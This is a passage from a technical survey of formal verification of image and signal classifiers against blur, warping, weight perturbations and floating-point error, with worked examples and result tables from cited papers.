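| Late noise | [4.5, 7.5] | [−7.5, 3.5] |

The first neuron gains nothing from the more precise encoding because its worst case is at z = 0, where there is no blur and the order doesn't matter.

Late noise is a sensible first attempt because it works with any verifier. If the verifier returns a counterexample, it gives a specific kernel K and noise s. A linear program can then check whether some early noise r within ±ε satisfies r ∗ K = s. If no such r exists, the counterexample is spurious for early noise, and the user can try the McCormick encoding.

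### Two unknown blurs in sequence

A second blur with a known kernel causes no difficulty, because it is just another fixed convolution. If both strengths are unknown, y for the first blur and z for the second, the image is

X + (X ∗ A₁)y + (X ∗ A₂)z + (X ∗ A₁ ∗ A₂)yz.

The only product of unknowns is yz, however many pixels the image has. The verifier can replace it with a third variable w, which makes the whole image affine in y, z and w. The McCormick bounds on w are w ≥ 0, w ≥ y + z − 1, w ≤ y and w ≤ z.

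Together they enclose a tetrahedron with one corner for each combination of y and z at 0 or 1. The relaxed set is therefore the convex hull of four real images: the sharp image, the image after each blur alone, and the image after both blurs. The largest error in w is 1/4, and halving the ranges of both y and z reduces it to 1/16.

Applying the three-tap blur twice in the running example gives a middle pixel of

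6 − 4y − 4z + 4yz,

which ranges from 2 to 6. If the verifier treats w as an independent variable between 0 and 1, it gets [−2, 10]. With w ≥ 0 as its only lower plane, the lower bound is still −2. With w ≥ y + z − 1, the terms in y and z cancel and the lower bound is exactly 2, so the choice of plane matters a lot.

The number of products grows quickly with the number of free variables. A sequence of n one-variable blurs has 2ⁿ − n − 1 different products, or four for three blurs. Two 5×5 kernels with every entry free have 25 · 25 = 625 products. But away from the border, two 5×5 convolutions are equivalent to one 9×9 convolution. A single free 9×9 kernel with wide enough bounds therefore covers the combined effect of both blurs without any products, although it also allows many kernels that the two blurs can't produce.

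### Uncertain network weights

A network's weights may be uncertain because of rounding, hardware faults or deliberate tampering. If the image is fixed and only one layer is uncertain, that layer's inputs are known numbers, so its output is affine in the weights. This is the same situation as an unknown blur of a fixed image. Products appear when the image varies too. For example, if the middle weight of the neuron (1, −1, 1) changes by δ, its input under the interpolated blur is

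8z − 6 + δ(6 − 4z),

which contains the product δz.

Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, used the affine case to calculate how far all the weights in one layer can change without altering a classification. They compared these certified limits with the changes made by an attack on a ten-layer digit classifier:

| Uncertain layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change in the attack |
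|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

The gap is a factor of about 21,000 at layer 7 and 9 at layer 10. These single-layer bounds involve no products of unknowns, so products can't explain the gap. Weng and colleagues attribute the smaller limits in earlier layers to relaxation error that builds up on the way to the output. The gap remains at the last layer probably because the attack had the harder task of also preserving the network's answers on other images.

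For several uncertain layers, Weng and colleagues use intervals. If an input has centre m and deviation d, and its weight W changes by Δ, the neuron receives (W + Δ)(m + d), which includes the product Δd. The method replaces this product with its largest possible size, the weight limit times the input's radius. This is sound but ignores all dependence between the two factors. (The lower bound as printed adds the term for Δm instead of subtracting it, which would make the bound unsound.)

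ModelStar, the part of NNV3 that handles uncertain weights, is a more recent approach. Tumlin and colleagues report that it is exact at the uncertain layer when only one layer is uncertain and the input is fixed, and that it soundly over-approximates when several layers are uncertain. They tested it on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing one layer at a time. When the fourth layer's weights could vary by 0.2% of their range, roughly the rounding error of 8-bit storage, ModelStar verified 69 of 100 images and the method by Weng and colleagues verified 13. Like the earlier results, this comparison measures how well the tools handle the layers after the uncertain one, not products.

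This test used fully connected layers, where each neuron has its own weights, so the outputs for a fixed input vary independently and form a box. A convolutional layer uses the same uncertain weights at every position, which links the outputs just as an unknown blur links pixels. Keeping this link takes one variable per weight, or 2,304 for a layer with 16 input and 16 output channels and 3×3 kernels. Tumlin and colleagues name the width and number of uncertain layers as ModelStar's main limits, because each extra variable makes the linear programs at later layers slower to solve.

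auto_LiRPA treats weights and images alike, as inputs to a computation graph, and relaxes the multiplication between them. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* used this to train small three-layer classifiers whose loss provably stays low when the weights change slightly. These classifiers tended to be more accurate on test data, especially when training used very large batches, though the paper doesn't rule out side effects of the training objective. The experiment doesn't measure how tight the product bounds are.

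The paper's language experiments give indirect evidence. A Transformer multiplies computed values together in its attention layers, so changing its input words creates products of unknowns. For a normally trained Transformer with 82.0% accuracy, interval bounds verified 0.6% of test sentences against replacing one word with a synonym, while linear bounds verified 65.0%. Attention contains other nonlinear functions, so products account for only part of this difference.

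### Branching on products

Neuron splitting for ReLU networks always splits the input range at zero, where the function bends. A product has no such point, and splitting the range of either factor tightens the relaxation but never makes it exact. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends α,β-CROWN to split the inputs of any nonlinear function, including products. It chooses split points from a precomputed table, which takes up 800 MB for multiplication and 4 MB for a function with one input.

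The table isn't necessary for an isolated product. The volume between one lower and one upper McCormick plane is proportional to the square of each factor's width, so a cut in the middle always minimizes the total volume, reducing it by half. The table is more useful if the same value also feeds another nonlinear function, as in an LSTM, a type of network for sequences that combines products with S-shaped activation functions.

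Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on several kinds of networks that contain products. The vision transformers are image classifiers with attention layers, and the power-grid problems check a network's operating plan against physical constraints. The image instances had noise of up to 1/255, or 0.01 for one LSTM. These are the numbers verified, with totals over four vision transformers and three LSTMs:

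| Networks | Not ruled out by an attack | No branching | Branching on ReLUs only | Branching on all nonlinearities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 300 | 22 | 235 | 242 |
| LSTMs | 298 | 107 | No ReLUs | 118 |
| Power grid | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Branching helped the transformers greatly, but nearly all of the improvement came from splitting ReLUs. Also branching on every other nonlinearity, including products, division and exponentials, gained only seven more instances out of 300. The LSTM gains are also modest, and come from splitting products and activation functions together. None of these experiments isolates the effect of branching on products.

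A blur with early noise should benefit more from splitting than these networks did. Its products all share the factor z, so one split on z tightens all of them, while the products in an attention layer have many different factors. There would still be too many noise variables to split, so the verifier would have to combine splits on z with ordinary neuron splitting.

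## Blurs that depend nonlinearly on width, angle or position

The kernel depends linearly on blur strength by construction, but it usually depends nonlinearly on the quantities that describe a physical blur, such as the width of a Gaussian, the length and angle of a camera's motion, or the position of a point of light on a sensor. As one of these quantities varies, the blurred image follows a curve through pixel space, and the straight segment between the curve's endpoints can contain none of the blurred images in between.

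### The width of a Gaussian blur

A Gaussian kernel of width σ gives a pixel at distance k from the centre a weight proportional to e^(−k²/(2σ²)). Let q = e^(−1/(2σ²)), which rises from 0 towards 1 as σ grows. On a single row with three taps, the normalised kernel is (q, 1, q)/(1 + 2q). This is the interpolated box blur from the running example, with strength

z = 3q/(1 + 2q).

The kernel for every width therefore lies on the segment from the identity to the box blur, so the linear encoding is exact. Width 0.5 corresponds to z ≈ 0.32 and width 1 to z ≈ 0.82. Although z depends nonlinearly on σ, this doesn't affect the encoding, because the verifier uses only the range of z.

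With five taps, the weights are proportional to (q⁴, q, 1, q, q⁴), so the ratio of an outer weight to an inner one is q³. That ratio is about 0.22 at σ = 1 and 0.0025 at σ = 0.5. Interpolating from the identity to the kernel for σ = 1 keeps it at 0.22 throughout:

| Kernel | Each outer weight | Each inner weight | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.0545 | 0.244 | 0.403 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.106 | 0.787 |
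| Interpolated, same centre as σ = 0.5 | 0.0195 | 0.087 | 0.787 |

The interpolated kernel gives the outer pixels over 70 times too much weight, but the effect on the image is smaller. For widths up to 1, the nearest interpolated kernel produces pixel values within about 0.06 of the full brightness range of the true Gaussian's, or 15 of 255 levels. One sound fix is therefore to add independent noise of that size to the interpolated blur. However, VeriDou's experiments allowed less noise than this, and few proofs succeeded with noise on every pixel.

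In two dimensions, even the 3×3 Gaussian is curved. It is a horizontal three-tap blur followed by a vertical one of the same strength, so the image is

X + (X ∗ A₁ + X ∗ A₂)z + (X ∗ A₁ ∗ A₂)z²,

where A₁ and A₂ belong to the horizontal and vertical box blurs. The only nonlinear term is z², and the same z² appears at every pixel. A verifier can replace it with a new variable and apply the McCormick bounds, which are off by at most 1/4 for z between 0 and 1. Cutting the range of z into n equal pieces divides this error by n², so ten pieces reduce it to 1/400.

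### The length of a motion blur

Reducing the strength of a long motion blur does not produce a shorter one. For example, a three-pixel motion blur turns the row (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) into (0, 2, 2, 2, 0). A five-pixel blur at strength z gives 1.2z at each of the four positions other than the centre. Since these four values are always equal, no z gives 2 next to the centre and 0 at the ends.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) specifies vertical motion blur by length instead of strength. Its datasets use kernels of 1 and 2 pixels, 3 and 4 pixels, and 5 and 6 pixels, and α,β-CROWN checks each specification in less than a second. If only whole-number lengths matter and the blur is always at full strength, a user can run the network once for each length. Mohapatra and colleagues checked shifts and square patches that hide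 part of the image this way, in under 1.5 seconds on average.

Real motion can have any length. Suppose the camera moves at constant speed along the row by ℓ pixels, and each sensor pixel records the nearest scene pixel at every moment. The weights are then the shares of the exposure time:

| Length ℓ | Centre | Each inner weight | Each outer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/ℓ | (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ) | 0 |
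| 3 to 5 | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ | (ℓ − 3)/(2ℓ) |

Within each row of the table, every kernel entry is affine in 1/ℓ. As the length ℓ grows, the kernel therefore moves in a straight line from the identity to the three-pixel blur, then along another to the five-pixel blur. Under this model, the linear encoding is exact if the verifier handles each segment separately, so covering all lengths up to 9 takes four one-variable queries.

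A single query can also cover both stretches. Let M₃ and M₅ be the images after the three-pixel and five-pixel blurs, and let s run from 0 to 2. The perturbed image is then

X + s(M₃ − X) + ReLU(s − 1)(M₅ − 2M₃ + X).

This needs one extra ReLU for the whole image, and lengths up to 9 need three.

Verifying a range of angles takes only one query per line pattern if the filter uses the nearest cell in each column, as with VeriDou's rotating line. If the filter instead spreads weight between neighbouring cells, its entries change continuously, and usually nonlinearly, with the angle.

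### Linear bounds on each pixel

A method for rotated images can handle curves of this kind. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) enclose each pixel's value between linear functions of the transformation parameter. They tested the method on rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, but it needs only a formula for each pixel's value and a limit on how fast that value can change with the parameter.

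Suppose σ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the image is again (0, 0, 6, 0, 0). With the five-tap Gaussian, the pixel values are:

| σ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle pixel | 4.72 | 3.98 | 3.42 | 2.99 | 2.67 | 2.42 |
| Its two neighbours | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| The two end pixels | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

To find a lower bound for the middle pixel, the method solves a small linear program for the line that stays at or below all six samples and has the smallest average gap to them. Here, that line passes through the samples at 0.7 and 0.8.

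That line is not yet a valid lower bound, because the true curve falls below it between the two samples. At σ = 0.75, the line is 0.0145 too high. The method therefore has to find the largest violation over the whole range and shift the line down by that amount.

The method bounds the gap between samples with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change. Between σ = 0.7 and σ = 0.8, the gap between the line and the curve changes by at most 0.62 per unit of σ. The gap is 0 at both ends, so it can't exceed 0.62 · 0.05 = 0.031 anywhere in the interval. Splitting the interval at 0.75 and using the known gap there lowers this bound to 0.023. The method keeps splitting until the bound is within a tolerance ε of the largest violation found at any sample.

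The final shift has to include ε because the largest sampled violation, which Batten and colleagues' printed algorithm returns, can be smaller than the true maximum by up to ε. A later version by Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, adds ε. It also checks some parameter values that the earlier method left out when it looked for the steepest change. Missing the steepest point would make the Lipschitz constant too small, and the resulting bound could be unsound.

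A single line can fit a strongly curved function poorly. Batten and colleagues therefore split the parameter range where the fit is worst and compute a line for each part. Each line must bound the samples from the whole range, so the verifier can apply all the lines at once. The set remains convex, and one verifier run covers the full range. Splitting the input instead would require a separate run for each part.

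### Results for rotation and camera motion

Batten and colleagues compared single-line bounds with two-piece bounds on 50 handwritten digits, using Venus with a limit of 30 minutes per query. On a convolutional network, two-piece bounds raised the share verified from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10°, and from 0% to 32% for translation. The gain was much smaller when they split a 30° rotation into ten 3° parts, because the curve is nearly straight over a short range. In that test they certified 90.8% with single lines and 92.9% with two pieces.

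Looser bounds can also produce false counterexamples. For shearing on a two-layer network, Venus verified 20% of the 50 images with single-line bounds and reported counterexamples for the rest. With two-piece bounds it verified 26%, so at least three of the counterexamples found with single-line bounds were images that shearing can't produce.

Durand and colleagues applied the method to changes in the position and angle of a camera viewing a flat surface, such as a road sign. They used two pieces for both the lower and upper bounds, and computed the pixels in parallel. For rotations of 5° on CIFAR-10, this cut the time to compute the bounds from 910 seconds to 99. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, computing the bounds still took an average of 1,859 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for verifying the network.

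Venus verified 76% of the digits when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, 25% at up to 5°, and none at up to 10°. Some of this decline reflects real errors by the network, and some may come from looser pixel bounds.

### Applying these bounds to blur

Neither paper tests a blur, but Gaussian width should be easier to bound than rotation. A rotated pixel reads from a moving position between the original pixels, so its value has a kink whenever that position crosses into a new cell. With a Gaussian of fixed size, each pixel is a smooth function of σ. The weight at distance k changes at the rate

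w′(k) = w(k) · (k² − m)/σ³,

where m is the weighted average of k² over the kernel. Multiplying each pixel in the neighbourhood by the largest possible rate for its weight, and adding up the absolute values, gives a Lipschitz constant.

The smoothness also makes splitting effective. For σ from 0.5 to 1, a linear upper bound for the end pixels is too high by at most 0.075. Splitting the range in half cuts the worst error to 0.024. For narrow ranges, each halving divides the error by about four.

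Because all the bounds use the same σ, they keep most of the dependence between pixels. The verifier treats the small gap between the lower and upper line at each pixel as independent of the others, so the perturbation set becomes a thin tube around the curve.

Many verifiers accept only an interval for each input, so they can't use sloping bounds directly. A prepended layer can represent these bounds if each pixel's lower and upper lines are parallel. The layer takes σ as one input and adds a separate noise variable for each pixel, with a range equal to the distance between that pixel's two lines. This has the same form as adding noise after an interpolated blur, except that the noise range is as small as possible for each pixel. Parallel lines are somewhat looser than the best pair. The extra inputs make splitting on the noise impractical, but the verifier can still split on σ and recompute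 the bounds for each piece.

### Interpolation weights built from ReLUs

Some nonlinear perturbations are piecewise linear, so a small ReLU network can compute them exactly. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* uses this approach for time-warping, where VeriS replaces sample i with the value at position i + z·c[i]. Here c[i] is a chosen offset and z is the strength of the warp.

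That position usually falls between two samples, so VeriS interpolates. The sample at position j gets the weight

ψ(k) = max(0, 1 − |k|), with k = i + z·c[i] − j.

The weight is 1 when the reading position is at j and falls to 0 one sample away. At position 3.4, for example, the third sample has weight 0.6 and the fourth has weight 0.4.

To write ψ with ReLUs, start from |k| = ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k). For any k, one of these terms is |k| and the other is 0. The outer maximum is also a ReLU, so

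ψ(k) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(k) − ReLU(−k)).

An affine layer computes every k from z, the ReLUs turn them into weights, and a second affine layer multiplies the weights by the recording's fixed samples. No two unknowns multiply, so the encoding is exact. (The paper's small worked example departs from this formula when an offset is larger than one sample. At full strength, its last output is 3.2, while the formula gives 2.8.)

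VeriS computes a weight for every pair of positions. This gives 22 million neurons for heart recordings and 48 million for speech. With NeuralSAT and a limit of 60 seconds per query, it solved 947 of 1,944 queries, or 49%. The table shows the number solved for each type of recording:

| Data | Queries per column | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 360 | 281 | 80 | 19 |
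| Heart signals | 288 | 240 | 203 | 124 |
| Total | 648 | 521 | 283 | 143 |

All 947 solved queries ended in proofs. The paper takes the absence of counterexamples as a sign that these warps preserve the structure of the signal. This is plausible, since an attack only has to search one variable, but 997 queries remain undecided.

VeriS merges separate multiplication and addition steps into one affine layer and replaces the absolute value with ReLUs. Without these two optimisations, the verifier solved none of the 1,944 queries. The experiment changes both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

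The ReLU form can't be tighter than the best linear relaxation of |k|, although the paper attributes part of the gain to a tighter relaxation. If k ranges from l to u, the linear upper bounds for ReLU(k) and ReLU(−k) add up to the line joining the endpoints of |k|, which is the best linear upper bound. The improvement probably comes from verifiers handling ReLUs better than absolute values.

The network could also be much smaller. Because the recording is fixed, each output sample is piecewise linear in z, with a kink only where its reading position passes an original sample. One ReLU per kink is enough, as in the formula for motion blur. If no sample moves by more than ten positions, a 4,000-sample recording needs fewer than 40,000 ReLUs instead of 48 million.

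An exact encoding can still give very loose bounds. With the rotation layer by Mohapatra and colleagues, a single pass certified rotations of only 0.006° on average for a five-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. Splitting each 0.5° interval into 100 parts that share relaxations raised the average to 14.81°. A grid search first found errors at 37.53° on average.

### A learned blur generator

Sometimes the blur has no convenient formula. In *veriFIRE*, an airborne infrared sensor is used to detect wildfires while they are still small and far away. Such a fire is smaller than a pixel, but the sensor's optics spread its light over a 5×5 patch. The manufacturer's nonlinear simulation computes this patch from the fire's horizontal and vertical position within its pixel and the width of the blur, which varies slightly between sensors. The whole patch is then multiplied by the fire's intensity.

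Standard verifiers can't process the simulation, so a small neural network, the generator, was trained to imitate it. The generator takes the four numbers and returns the 25 pixel values of the patch. It has three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 neurons. A fixed affine layer then places the patch in the middle of a recorded background image, and the result goes to the fire detector. The property to verify is that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of the four numbers within their ranges.

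The project also checked a simpler property with one parameter. It multiplied the intensity of a fixed fire pattern by a factor between 1 and 2 and required that the detector's score never drop below its starting value. This needs only an affine layer. α,β-CROWN ran both sets of queries:

| Property | Inputs | Time limit or longest run | Verified | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising intensity | 1 | All done within 5 minutes | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
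| Blur, position and intensity | 4 | 4-hour limit | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The blur queries ran on a GPU and the intensity queries on a single CPU core, so comparing their times underestimates the difference in difficulty. Input splitting has to check far more pieces when there are four inputs, and the generator's neurons add relaxation error before the image reaches the detector. The two properties also have different output conditions, which may explain part of the gap.

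The number of blur queries is unclear. The experiment description gives 1,698, but the results section gives 2,011, which matches the sum of the counts for the three outcomes. The reported average time of 2,188 seconds across all queries is misleading because it counts each timeout as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as four hours gives an average of about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours.

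A more basic limitation is that the proofs apply to the learned generator, not the manufacturer's simulation. The project compared the two on training data and separate validation data, and found errors below the sensor's noise floor. The comparison covered only sampled points, so the error could be larger elsewhere in the range. Even a small error can matter if the detector's score is close to the threshold. Verifying the generator is future work.

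A proved limit on the generator's error would close this gap. If its error were at most δ at every pixel, the verifier could add 25 noise variables between −δ and δ to the patch, and its proof would cover the real simulation. The Lipschitz method could establish δ by comparing the generator with the simulation over the whole range of parameters. The method would need a limit on how fast the simulation's output can change, which may be hard to obtain when the simulation is code with no formula. Searching four dimensions would also take far more samples than searching one.

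### Randomised smoothing for Gaussian blur

Randomised smoothing avoids encoding the blur or analysing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that applies random perturbations to an image, runs the network on each version, and returns the most probable class. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses random Gaussian blurs as the perturbations.

The method depends on the fact that the squared widths, v = σ², of successive Gaussian blurs add. Blurring by v₁ and then by v₂ has the same effect as blurring once by v₁ + v₂, so blurring the image by v before classification adds v to the squared width of every random blur.

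Suppose the random squared width follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, and the network gives the correct class with probability p. After the extra blur, total amounts below v no longer occur, and each larger amount becomes e^(v/μ) times as likely as before. In the worst case, all the network's errors happen at those larger amounts. Their total probability then grows from 1 − p to e^(v/μ)(1 − p). The smoothed classifier's answer can't change while this is below 1/2, which gives the certificate

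v < μ · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

For p = 0.99, the certified squared width is about 3.9 times the mean. The certificate covers a continuous range of widths and needs no linear approximation. Network size affects only how long each run takes.

The exact value of p is unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 random blurs per image. They allow a 0.1% chance that this bound is wrong. On 500 test images per dataset, they report:

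| Dataset | Largest certified σ | Certified and correct | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 pixels | 90.6% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 pixels | 63.6% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 6 pixels | 51.6% | 8.2% |

These are strong blurs. The largest box blur in Brückner and Lomuscio's experiments, with nine taps, has a width of only 2.6 pixels by the same measure. The ImageNet photographs, at 224×224 pixels, are also much larger than any image in the blur verification experiments.

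However, these percentages are not comparable with those from a verifier, because the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction. It does not cover the same network run once on an image. Li and colleagues also trained their networks on randomly transformed images, whereas a verifier can analyse an existing network without changing it. A sound proof does not have the certificate's 0.1% chance of error.

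The rule for combining blurs is also exact only for ideal Gaussians. Applying a five-tap Gaussian with σ² = 1 twice gives a centre weight of 0.287, while applying one with σ² = 2 once gives 0.304. Larger kernels reduce this mismatch, but rounding the blurred image to whole brightness levels adds another error. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, identify rounding and interpolation as the reasons transformations such as rotation don't combine exactly. They bound the resulting error and include it in their certificates.

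Later methods have done little better on Gaussian blur. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies 67.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.6% for TSS, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports 59% in its own blur test, the same as the best competing method. GSmooth's larger contribution is to extend smoothing to defocus, zoom and rotational blur, which don't combine by simple addition. Its certified accuracy is lower for these than for Gaussian blur.

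## What a blur certificate leaves out

A blur certificate covers exactly the images that the encoding produces. A real camera can produce different images, because the encoding simplifies the physics of the blur and how the camera stores the result. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds every intermediate result.

### The edge of the frame

Zero padding darkens the edges of a blurred image. For example, the three-tap box blur turns the uniform row (6, 6, 6) into (4, 6, 4). On an all-white 32×32 photograph, a full 9×9 box blur darkens 448 of the 1,024 pixels and leaves the corners at 25/81, or 31%, of their brightness. A shaking camera pointed at a white wall doesn't produce these dark edges, so an unsafe verdict may come from an image that the camera can't record.

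Brückner and Lomuscio compute their layers with PyTorch's Conv2d, whose default padding value is 0, and don't state whether they changed it. The padding value hardly matters for handwritten digits, which have black borders, but it could affect the CIFAR-10 results.

Zero padding also breaks the neighbourhood bounds of Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which ignore positions outside the image. For the image (6, 6, 6), these bounds give the range [6, 6] at every pixel, but the blurred value at the border is 4. Including 0 in the border pixels' neighbourhoods fixes this.

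Replicate padding, which repeats the nearest edge pixel, leaves (6, 6, 6) unchanged and keeps the layer affine, but its values are only a guess at what lay outside the frame. A user who has a larger photograph can blur it and then crop. Otherwise, each outside pixel is an unknown p between 0 and 1 that enters the image only through the product pz. Since pz can take any value from 0 to z, a verifier that accepts linear inequalities can represent it exactly as a variable w with 0 ≤ w ≤ z. A 9×9 kernel on a 32×32 colour image needs 1,728 such variables.

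### Clipping

Sharpening can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, outside the range an image file stores. The clipping step that Mohapatra and colleagues used for brightness, ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), brings them back into range.

Take the row (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) with replicate padding and the one-row sharpen kernel (−1/2, 2, −1/2). The prepended layer computes

(0.2 − 0.3z, 0.8 + 0.6z, 0.2 − 0.3z).

The middle pixel reaches white at z = 1/3, and the outer pixels reach black at z = 2/3. At full strength, the layer outputs (−0.1, 1.4, −0.1), but the stored image is (0, 1, 0).

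Each crossing makes one of the new ReLUs unstable. With a single strength variable, a pixel moves in only one direction, so it can cross only one of the two limits. Pixels that start at exactly 0 or 1 add no unstable neurons, because sharpening never moves them into the range. A 32×32 colour photograph therefore adds at most 3,072 unstable neurons. Their kinks are at known strengths, so splitting the range of z at those strengths removes the error they cause.

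### Rounding to 256 levels

Image files usually store each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels. If the numbers in the running example are levels, the blur (2z, 6 − 4z, 2z) produces only seven different stored images. The margin in the last column is the one used earlier, the second neuron's output plus the middle pixel minus 2.5:

| Strength | Stored image | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | (0, 6, 0) | 3.5 |
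| 0.125 to 0.25 | (0, 5, 0) | 2.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | (1, 5, 1) | 2.5 |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | (1, 4, 1) | 1.5 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | (1, 3, 1) | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | (2, 3, 2) | 1.5 |
| 0.875 to 1 | (2, 2, 2) | 1.5 |

Rounding changes a pixel by at most half a level, or 1/510 of the brightness range. A verifier can account for this error by adding an independent interval of that size to every pixel after the convolution. The layer that Duong and colleagues built for sensor noise already has this form, and their noise limit of 0.04 is about 20 times the maximum rounding error.

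The interval adds one input per pixel and can make a proof fail unnecessarily. In the example, it includes the image (1.125, 2.25, 1.125), whose margin is −0.25, although every image a file can store has a margin of at least 0.5.

If the blur has one strength variable, a user can test every stored image it can produce. Each stored value changes about once per level it moves, so if the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph move by ten levels on average, there are about 31,000 different images, which a GPU can classify in seconds. This settles the query for the network as it actually runs, with no relaxation. The list of images is complete only if the application computes the blur accurately, because a tiny error near a threshold can change the stored level. The approach fails for kernels with many free entries, which can produce far too many images to test.

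### Light and stored values

Motion and defocus mix light before the camera converts it into pixel values. Most image files store gamma-corrected values, roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2, which leaves more levels for dark tones. Convolving the stored values therefore averages gamma-corrected values instead of the light intensities that real blur averages.

The error is large at a sharp edge. In the earlier example of a black pixel next to a white region, convolving the stored values with a 3×3 box blur gives 1/3, or level 85. A camera that receives a third of the white light would store (1/3)^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.61, or level 155. None of the experiments above allowed enough noise to cover this 70-level difference.

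To correct for this, a user can raise the photograph's values to the power 2.2, build the affine layer from the results, and apply the power 1/2.2 to each output. Because the photograph is fixed, only the last step adds nonlinear functions of z, one for each pixel value. A pure power curve is infinitely steep at black, which would rule out the Lipschitz method for bounding curved pixel values. The common sRGB standard avoids this with a straight line of slope 12.92 near black. Software that blurs the stored file directly often skips the conversion to light, and the simple encoding is then correct.

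*Blur2seq* (2025), a method for removing camera shake from photographs, follows the physical order when making its training images, blurring the sharp image before applying the sensor's response. The order also matters for overexposed lights. Suppose a lamp sends ten times as much light as the sensor can record, so the sharp photograph stores it as 1. A five-pixel motion spreads the light over five pixels, each at twice the sensor's limit, and the camera records a white streak. Convolving the stored photograph instead gives a dim streak of 0.2. No encoding can correct this from the file alone, because it doesn't contain the lamp's true brightness.

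### Blur that varies across the scene

A single kernel blurs every part of the image in the same way. Suppose the row (0, 6, 0, 0, 6, 0) shows two objects and only the left one moves, which blurs the row to (2, 2, 2, 0, 6, 0). No three-tap kernel can produce this result, because the second and fifth pixels have identical neighbours in the original row, so the kernel would give them the same value.

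*Motion Blur Robust Wheat Pest Damage Detection with Dynamic Fuzzy Feature Fusion* (2026) distinguishes blur caused by camera shake from blur caused by leaves moving in the wind, and trains its detector on images blurred all over and images blurred only inside labelled boxes. Blur from camera shake can also vary across the image. If a camera rotates by 1° around the centre of a 224×224 photograph, the corners move by 2.8 pixels and the centre stays still.

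If the user knows the outline of the moving object, the encoding can give it its own strength. Let the mask M be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The image is then

X + z₁M·(P₁ ∗ X − X) + z₂(1 − M)·(P₂ ∗ X − X),

which is affine in the two strengths. In the example, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 give the row with one moving object. The outline itself stays inexact, because a moving object uncovers background that the sharp photograph doesn't show. For a blur that varies smoothly, such as camera rotation, one strength is enough. The layer needs only the sharp image and a fully blurred one, and a camera simulator can supply the second.

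### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In 32-bit single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. A convolution adds many products, and different libraries add them in different orders. *TAO* (2025) notes that merged operations and changes in scheduling can also make a deployed network's output vary.

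Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to find counterexamples. They darkened images until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove them robust, then looked for a nearby image that the real software misclassified. Across five implementations of the same convolutional layers, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, was used in a fifth of the cases and accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. This success rate does not estimate how often ordinary photographs would be misclassified, because the search chose images at the edge of robustness.

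In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured the distances at which rounding causes false certificates, using a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and three normally trained networks that run in single precision. Near decision boundaries, Murray found false certificates only at Euclidean distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over test images with whole-number brightness levels found none at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. The search could have missed some, but rounding seems to be a minor problem for such networks. In half precision (16 bits), false certificates appeared at distances of 0.0004 to 0.009.

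This reassurance does not hold when the weights come from an untrusted source. Murray and *No Soundness in the Real World* both show that someone who controls the weights can make the difference between the network as modeled in the proof and the network as it runs large enough to matter.

Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding, and compared it with GPUPoly. The table gives the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly:

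| Data | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The two tools certify different perturbation sets, so it is more useful to compare the two columns for each tool than to compare the tools with each other. GPUPoly allows for rounding in every product, and these allowances build up through the layers, whereas Murray's certifier subtracts a single allowance from the final margin. The GPUPoly figures come from a lenient version that undercounts the rounding. Neither tool lost any certificates in double precision (64 bits), so running the network that way is a simple remedy where speed permits.

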